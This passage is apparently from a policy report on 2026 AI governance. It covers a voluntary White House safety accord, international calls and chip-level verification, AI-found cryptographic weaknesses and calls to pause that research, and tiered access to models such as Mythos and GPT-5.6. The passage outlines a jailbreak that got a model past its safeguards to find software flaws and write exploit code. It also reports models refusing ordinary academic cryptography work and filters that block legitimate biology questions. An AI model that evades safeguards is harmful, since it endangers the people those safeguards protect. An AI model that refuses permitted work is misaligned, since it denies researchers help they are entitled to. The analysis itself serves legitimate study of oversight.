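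- **An internal team.** It checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and see that problems get fixed.

None of the four commitments limits self-improvement. A company could meet them all while AI systems did all of its research, as long as it monitored those systems. The accord sets no waiting period, no cap on capabilities or computing power, and no level of risk at which a company must stop. It does cover models in training, unlike rules that apply only at release. The four layers don't require auditors to ask how a company controls its automated research, though a conscientious auditor might well do so.

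The signatories also declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). This principle does not help with the competitive trap, in which each company's safest course depends on what the others do. But the companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Such meetings are mostly lawful under antitrust law, and common standards could later form the basis of a common limit.

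Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the commitments don't give any company the right to inspect another, and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

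The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

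The deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor as promised, but not whether the auditor is any good. In the table's terms, they raise the chance of detecting some broken promises, but the penalty is still little more than embarrassment.

Supporters describe the accord differently. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and, according to Basu, treated the work as finished. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that innovation includes better safety methods.

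Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents, and said the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, said only strong liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" would reduce the risks.

The critics have some recent evidence for their doubts. Rugaber and colleagues and Deutscher note that the companies were already doing part of what the accord asks, but this did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Basu also cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-in. An internal team like the one the accord requires would not have helped if managers had ignored it too. The best answer is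 that an auditor and a board committee give such warnings two more ways to reach someone with authority, and that companies might have refused to sign anything stricter.

### What governments have agreed

If American companies slowed down, the same problem would remain between countries. Eight days before the accord, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Norway and Finland led the effort, joined by countries including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not join.

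The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Of these proposals, the institution comes closest to a limit on self-improvement, because AI research ability could be one of the thresholds. But the signatories do not name any thresholds, and they propose only that states meet when one is crossed.

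The call came at the start of the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" and that Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common test standards and better disclosure of incidents.

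Aguirre considers such calls welcome but too weak. The Future of Life Institute also wants every country to close its market to companies that fail basic safety requirements. Even a country with no frontier company of its own can threaten to do this. If the European Union and a dozen other large economies together shut out a company that raced, the penalty could be large. But their own hospitals and businesses would lose access to some of the best models, so companies might doubt that governments would go through with it.

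That same week, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the channel doesn't let either government see what the other is training. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 but didn't sign their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles until 1972.

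Trump showed no interest in going further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he told reporters on September 29, and said there was no "second place" in the race. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the progress at the summit. A shared danger of losing control of AI would give both countries something to gain from an agreement. Refusing one would make sense if each side's gain were always the other's loss, because no agreement could then benefit both. A lead also gives a country more to offer in negotiations, and it may not last.

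China's government has stated its position mostly in general terms. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and for equal attention to development and security. It also opposes forming exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

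Neither proposal involves slowing down. China's objection to exclusive groups also conflicts with Amodei's plan to deny it advanced chips. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that a slowdown on American terms would preserve an American lead, so an agreement would probably have to offer them something, such as access to chips or a say in the rules. But the existing statements show that Beijing accepts human control of AI as a subject for international negotiation.

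A smaller group went further on November 9 with the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands; ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI; and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The companies also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

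This promise will mean little for OpenAI and Anthropic until the United States has binding federal standards for their models. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version, lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

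On November 23, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends in December, so a successor will have to pursue the framework. General Assembly resolutions generally do not bind states. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them.

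| Agreement or call | US government | Chinese government | Companies | Limit on self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Call for Control, September 21 | Not a party | Not a party | None | None, though states would meet if models crossed unspecified thresholds |
| US–China incident channel, September | Party | Party | None | None |
| White House accord, September 29 | Party | Not a party | Six American companies | None |
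| Paris Call, November 9 | Not a party | Not a party | Ten, without Google and Meta | None |

Public campaigns want more. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

### What verification would require

The United States and China would each need to know that the other was keeping to an agreement, without either handing over its models or military secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could do this for AI development and use that involves thousands of advanced chips. It concludes that they could eventually combine six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

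Inspectors would have to find out whether a country had undeclared large data centres and check what the declared ones were doing. They could search for undeclared centres by tracking chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and by looking for the heavy use of electricity and cooling that a big data centre needs. Software is much harder to track because anyone can copy it in minutes.

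Inspectors could check a declared data centre by having some of its jobs run again. A device attached to the chips would store a hash (an identifying code) of each job's program, data and results, and inspectors would later choose jobs at random. The developer would load the originals into a sealed computer that both countries trust, which would rerun the jobs and compare the codes. The computer would report only whether the codes match and whether each job was within the rules, so the inspectors would never see the model.

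A modest number of such checks can be enough to catch a violation. If 10% of the jobs break the rules, inspectors who examine 30 have a 96% chance of finding at least one that does. If only 1% break the rules, the chance falls to 26%, so inspectors would need far more checks to find a small hidden programme.

How well this works depends on what the agreement limits. A cap on the computing power used in a training run is fairly easy to check, because the records show how many chips ran and for how long. A waiting period is harder to check, but the codes could reveal which model a company's research agents were using. A ban on using AI for AI research would be much harder to enforce, because rerunning a job would not show whether the company meant it to improve a model's abilities or its safety.

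Using several approaches helps because a cheat has to evade all of them. Suppose each of the six has only a 20% chance of catching a violation. If they are independent, together they catch it 74% of the time, and the penalty in the two-company table would have to exceed about 1.4. But a country that built a secret data centre with unmonitored chips would evade all three technical approaches. The three that rely on people would together catch it 49% of the time, and the penalty would have to exceed about 2. Whistleblowers also face much greater danger in some countries than in others, so the chance of catching a violation would differ between the two sides.

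Baker and colleagues caution that some of the technology has not yet been built or stress-tested. They also want safeguards against abuse, since a device that monitors every large data centre could help a government spy on rivals or control who may use AI. Devices attached from outside could matter more at first than features built into new chips, partly because millions of chips already in use were not designed with treaties in mind.

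Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware verification now, so that it is available for a future agreement between the United States and China. The governments and companies behind the Paris Call could test verification devices in their own data centres without waiting for either country. These tests could show, before a treaty relies on the devices, how easily a determined engineer can fool them.

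## Should AI-run research in other sciences be restricted?

Few people want a general limit on automated science. The existing requests concern narrow areas, mainly code-breaking and dangerous biology. Most would let the research continue but restrict who may see a result or use a model. In December 2026, however, news reports said the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency disputes those reports.

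### Who has asked for limits

The best-known calls for restrictions do not cover other sciences. The employees' statement of July concerns AI research done by AI, and the 2025 statement on superintelligence would allow an AI system that only designed drugs. Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within a decade, so a ban on automated biology would remove one of his main reasons for building it. The legislation he proposed in June would require tests of whether models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the White House accord calls for companies to monitor similar risks. Neither measure would stop a field of research. Slower development of frontier models would indirectly slow other sciences, because mathematicians and biologists use the same models as everyone else.

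A limit on a whole field would also be hard to define. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly any computer can solve certain logic problems. Researchers soon used the refutation to find slightly faster attacks on some cryptographic systems. A ban on AI-run cryptography would not have covered the refutation, which was about logic problems.

### The lattice results

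Cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Most of the internet relies on two older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

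On November 30, Anthropic published lattice results that an unreleased Claude model had found. Two weeks earlier, it had shown them to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day as the results. The most prominent result is a new attack for quantum computers that exploits the extra structure that makes the NIST standards efficient. Against the standards as they are, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations, vastly more than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach.

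The result still matters because of how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem. In the illustrative example below, an older attack on a problem of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(20 · (log₂ n)²).

| Size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^1280 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^1024 steps | 2^2000 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4096 steps | 2^2880 steps |
| 16,384 | 2^16384 steps | 2^3920 steps |

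The new attack is far worse than the older one at small sizes but far better at large ones. If researchers could reduce the 20 to 2, it would need 2^128 steps at the smallest size, fewer than the older attack but still too many to carry out. The panel expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will make the real standards easier to break. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so a speed-up that appears as n grows does not directly apply to them.

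Other results in the collection strengthen the case for lattice systems without the extra structure. The panel advised continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so that operators can replace one method quickly. It welcomed such research by AI companies and asked them to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. A strong model's failure to break a system is useful evidence that the system is secure, and a company could not provide that evidence if it stopped looking for attacks.

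### The withheld findings

A separate set of discoveries is still secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government about faster-than-expected progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

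The public heard of this on December 2, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. The agency cited recent discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and said it posed no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

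Neither the government nor the companies would say which standards were weaker, or by how much. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the increasingly dire speculation that followed, including fears that banks would become vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. In *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), an unnamed US official says that "people don't need to hoard food".

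On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to ease concern with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

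They did not announce a pause. They argued that American companies are not the only ones doing AI research, and promised to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

### The reported request for a pause

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause cryptography research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency reportedly wanted the companies to stop and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. Reuters reported that the agency was considering limits on such research (cited in Abdullahi, 2026, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research*).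 On December 8, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI and pushed back on the reports of a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

If the agency did ask, it had a serious reason. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Nobody can steal a method before it is found, and finding one in 2026, while most systems still use the older cryptography, would do more damage than finding it in 2035. A small team would also have fewer people and computers to protect.

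The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award, accepts part of this. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she distinguishes being careful about publishing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies, and that people come to trust systems that have survived attempts to break them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in cryptography, though her view is common in the field.

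Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, similarly argues that limits could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found large companies and independent experts making the same case about national security. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), had written that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at finding faults, because the world is replacing its older encryption methods and choosing new ones.

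Much of this disagreement is about how a rival would get a dangerous method. A pause would help if China could get the method only by stealing it from an American company, but if Chinese researchers would soon find it themselves, a pause would mostly keep defenders from learning what to fix. The joint statement somewhat supports the second view, because two companies found weaknesses independently within months. But both companies have frontier models, and developers with weaker models might take longer.

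### How long a secret can last

If five other groups each have the same chance p of rediscovering a withheld result every month, the chance that none of them has done so after m months is (1 − p)^(5m). Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves roughly seven months to move their own systems, while many hospitals and small firms will probably need years.

| Each group's monthly chance | Secret lasts 7 months | Secret lasts 24 months |
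|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 30% |
| 3% | 34% | 3% |
| 10% | 3% | Less than 0.1% |

With these invented numbers, secrecy protects organisations that move quickly much better than slow ones. It cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded to decrypt later, a practice the NSA says is happening. Pausing research at two companies would not change these odds for results the companies have already found.

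Secrets in cryptography used to last longer. In 1973, Clifford Cocks of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ invented essentially the same method as RSA, which three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reinvented in 1977. In about 1974, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of analysing ciphers, and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. IBM had already strengthened the American standard cipher against it, but other designers had no warning, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable. AI will probably shorten these delays, because rival groups no longer need a rare human expert to make the same discovery.

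### What restrictions cost cryptographers

The added safeguards also affect people outside the companies. The cryptographer Paul Grubbs considers the safety concerns legitimate, but fears that the restrictions under consideration could be a catastrophe for public research. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that models have begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work that the models would have done a few weeks earlier. While Grubbs was writing, Anthropic announced broad new restrictions on using its models for cryptography.

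These refusals could make it harder for outsiders to check the companies' claims. The panel that reviewed the lattice results used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost. If outside experts can't use strong models for such work, they will take longer to determine whether a published attack is dangerous, and may get it wrong.

Grubbs also suspects that AI safety could give the NSA the control over academic cryptography that it has sought on and off for half a century. In 1978, the US government ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep a cipher invention secret, but withdrew the order within months after protests. In 1981, a group of academics and NSA representatives recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Authors were still free to publish under that system. Control over AI models could be stricter, because a model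 can refuse to help with research before there is any paper to review.

The NSA has mixed incentives, since it can use a secret weakness to read foreign communications. But in its December advisory, the agency told people to replace the vulnerable systems, which would make any such weakness less useful to it.

### Checking a result that nobody may see

Anthropic took a more open approach in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weakened version and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check, because even if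 a computer verifies a formal proof, experts still have to judge whether the theorem means what the authors think it does.

Outsiders can't do either for the findings announced in December. They have to trust two companies and several governments, which have consulted one another about what to disclose.

Some withheld results could be checked without being published. If a company could break a cipher in practice, an outsider could encrypt a random message and ask the company to read it. A correct answer would prove the ability without revealing the method. This wouldn't work for a weakness that no existing computer could exploit. The company could instead publish a hash of its proof, so that it could later show it had the proof by that date, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether the proof was correct. They would need a trusted panel to read it in private. Cryptographers have some practice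 with this, because the lattice papers went through a similar review before publication.

Even a convincing check would reveal that a weakness exists and in which system, which would give researchers a much better idea of where to look. The companies' silence about details is therefore reasonable, but it also prevents anyone from testing their assurance that the public is in no immediate danger.

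### Biology

In biology, AI companies mostly rely on their models to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's September report of attempts to get Claude's help with bioweapons research is good evidence that some people want such help, but it doesn't show that they could have used the answers. A company also sees only its own users' requests, so such reports leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

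Experts disagree about how much difference AI makes. In 2025, the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published a test of practical virology problems. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The results suggest AI can supply advice that once required years of training. But laboratory work also takes manual skill. In a randomised trial that summer, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks, with or without AI. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, against 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Models have improved a great deal since both studies, and neither study measured what a trained biologist could do with AI.

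Safeguards can block many more questions from legitimate biologists than from attackers, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a model gets a million biology questions, of which 100 come from people planning harm. A filter that stops 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 95 harmful questions and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the blocked questions would be legitimate. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would lower the number of legitimate questions blocked to about 1,000. Blocking even 9,999 may be worth it to prevent a pandemic, but the burden falls heavily on people who study dangerous viruses to make vaccines, since their questions look most like an attacker's.

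Biologists have also tried withholding results. In 2011, two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended publishing the papers without key details, but officials found no workable way to share those details only with scientists who needed them. In 2012, the board approved revised versions, and the journals published both in full. Anyone who wants to limit access to AI-generated biology would also have to find a way to share it only with the scientists who need it.

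Withholding a method may also achieve less in biology than in cryptography, where a method for breaking a cipher no longer matters once companies have replaced that cipher everywhere they use it. Nobody can replace the human immune system, so a method for making a virus more dangerous could remain a threat for decades.

On the other hand, biology offers more places to intervene. An attacker needs materials and a laboratory, and companies that make DNA to order can screen those orders. Governments can also restrict experiments, which can be dangerous even without an attacker because a virus can escape from a laboratory. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. A rule like that would also apply to experiments designed by AI, as long as the laboratory depended on government money.

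## Who may use the strongest models, and who decides?

AI companies decide who may use most frontier models, and in June 2026 the US government began deciding too. The limits range from checking a customer's identity to keeping a model inside the company. Companies publish some of their criteria but rarely offer a way to appeal a refusal, and the government keeps its rules secret. These limits can give defenders a head start of some months before anyone may be able to download an open-weight model of similar strength.

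### Five levels of access

The mildest form of gated access is an identity check. Since 2025, OpenAI has required developers to verify their organisation with a government ID before they can build on some of its strongest models. Anthropic refuses to serve companies with majority owners in countries it does not support, such as China. These checks discourage people who want to stay anonymous and make bans harder to evade, but they don't reveal what a verified customer intends to do.

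A company can also let everyone use a model but block certain uses. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one model that the company sells under two names. Fable 5.2, the public version, has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas of hacking and biology. Mythos 5.2 gives vetted organisations more of those abilities. The safeguards have little effect on performance elsewhere. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

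The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, adds that the first Fable model was weaker than Mythos at AI research. That makes this one of the few access restrictions directly relevant to self-improvement, though it did not apply to Anthropic's own work.

Stricter controls limit access to approved users. Security teams can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and biologists to its Life Sciences Verification Program. By default, Anthropic stores Mythos customers' prompts and the model's responses for 30 days to look for misuse.

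An even stricter option is to release a model only to partners the company invites. Finally, a company can keep a model for internal use, as Anthropic did with the Claude model behind its lattice results. It can also withhold what a model has discovered, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their other cryptographic findings.

| Form of access | Who decides | Main criterion | What a refused user can do |
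|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The company | Identity, location and sometimes ownership | Send better documents, or ask the company to reconsider |
| Blocked capabilities | Automatic filters that the company sets | Content of the request | Use a weaker model, or apply for approved access |
| Approved users | The company | Professional role and purpose | Apply again |
| Selected partners | The company, in some cases with the government | Importance to widely used software; the government's criteria are secret | Wait for a wider release |
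| Internal use only | The company | Its own view of the risk | Nothing |

None of these lets a refused user appeal to anyone independent. This matters most to people with an unusual but legitimate purpose. Company staff have good reason to refuse doubtful cases, because turning away a genuine defender loses them one customer, while approving an attacker could contribute to a disaster. An outside reviewer would weigh the two mistakes differently.

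### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's reason, that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the news aggregator Particle News, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

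Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, to give them a head start on attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other groups got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million for the security of open-source software. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, in more than fifteen countries.

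The restriction had support outside the company. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me", arguing that the software industry needed time to prepare.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that such models find. Many partners have also begun using the model to write patches and to check new software before they release it.

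The security firm VulnCheck examined the results more critically, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in November in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% had a recorded fix. The true share could be higher if maintainers repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger, or if partners privately fixed their own products. A list of thousands of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous, because an attacker who stole it would not need a strong model.

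### The June export-control order

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

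According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. All the models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

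One of those models was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government had withdrawn a product over an ability that a Chinese competitor already offered. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier companies, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

The government hasn't made its case in public, but it has a reasonable reply. Officials learned within three days of the launch that someone had got past safeguards that Anthropic considered its strongest yet. They could not know at once that the method was narrow. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities. Without safeguards, the underlying model was better at hacking than almost any person. A short suspension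 while experts investigated was a defensible precaution. Barring only foreigners is harder to defend, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens conversations, and says it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable passes a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user.

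On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Both models came back on July 1, nineteen days after the order, though Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

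Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to have its staff help test them. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Bove describes the result as an uneasy truce, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while the government could switch off its best products.

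Anthropic had few ways to contest the order. It could appeal to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court. Anthropic objected that the order did not come from the kind of process it had asked for, which was one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

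### OpenAI's programmes and the limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had its own access restrictions before the government became involved. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three tiers in the spring, according to the small news site Claw Times. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got a version that would help with tasks such as analysing malicious software. The most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to people who protect critical infrastructure. It would help them test their own systems by attacking them, which the ordinary model would refuse to do.

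Tiers like these suit hacking because the same request can be harmless or criminal depending on who makes it. A bank's security team and a thief might both ask how to get past the bank's login page. A filter based only on wording would treat both requests the same way, but an AI company that has vetted the security team can allow its request.

The government took part in choosing the customers for GPT-5.6. On June 26, OpenAI released the model's three versions to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages, but not that the government would have to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more mildly that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but wrote that such a process should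 not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman discussed it with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, two days before the release. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not, on its own, turn them into a complete working attack. It therefore stayed below the company's "critical" threshold.

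The limits lasted thirteen days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration then gave OpenAI "the green light", and the models went on general sale on July 9.

Companies' own warnings helped bring this about. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that David Sacks blamed Amodei for the extra scrutiny, saying Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". A company that keeps a model from the public because it is dangerous should expect the government to want to know who gets it.

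### The government's secret framework

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, ten days before the action against Anthropic. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it reaches certain classified benchmarks, which the government may never publish. The developer then works with the government and "select trusted partners" to protect critical infrastructure. The review focuses on hacking ability and other national security risks.

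The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A legal analysis on the website Just Security argues that the order could not have created one anyway, because that would take an act of Congress or an existing legal power that the order does not invoke.

Officials finished the framework by August 1 but did not publish it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that may see the details. Five senators wrote to the administration on August 3 to ask for answers, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

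Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of government power, requested the records in August and sued on September 1. Allen (2026) explains the group's reasons in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group wants frontier models tested rigorously, but says the administration has a history of favouring some companies and punishing others. The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

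In a letter of October 30, it withheld everything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of those records, which come to 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as the record that covers its legal authority
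- 28 messages to AI companies, naming the partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and would reveal confidential business information, because the partners' names came from customer lists the companies had submitted.

The list suggests that companies propose early users and the government clears them. The messages are dated June 25 to September 17, so officials were still clearing users after they had finished the framework and more than two months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

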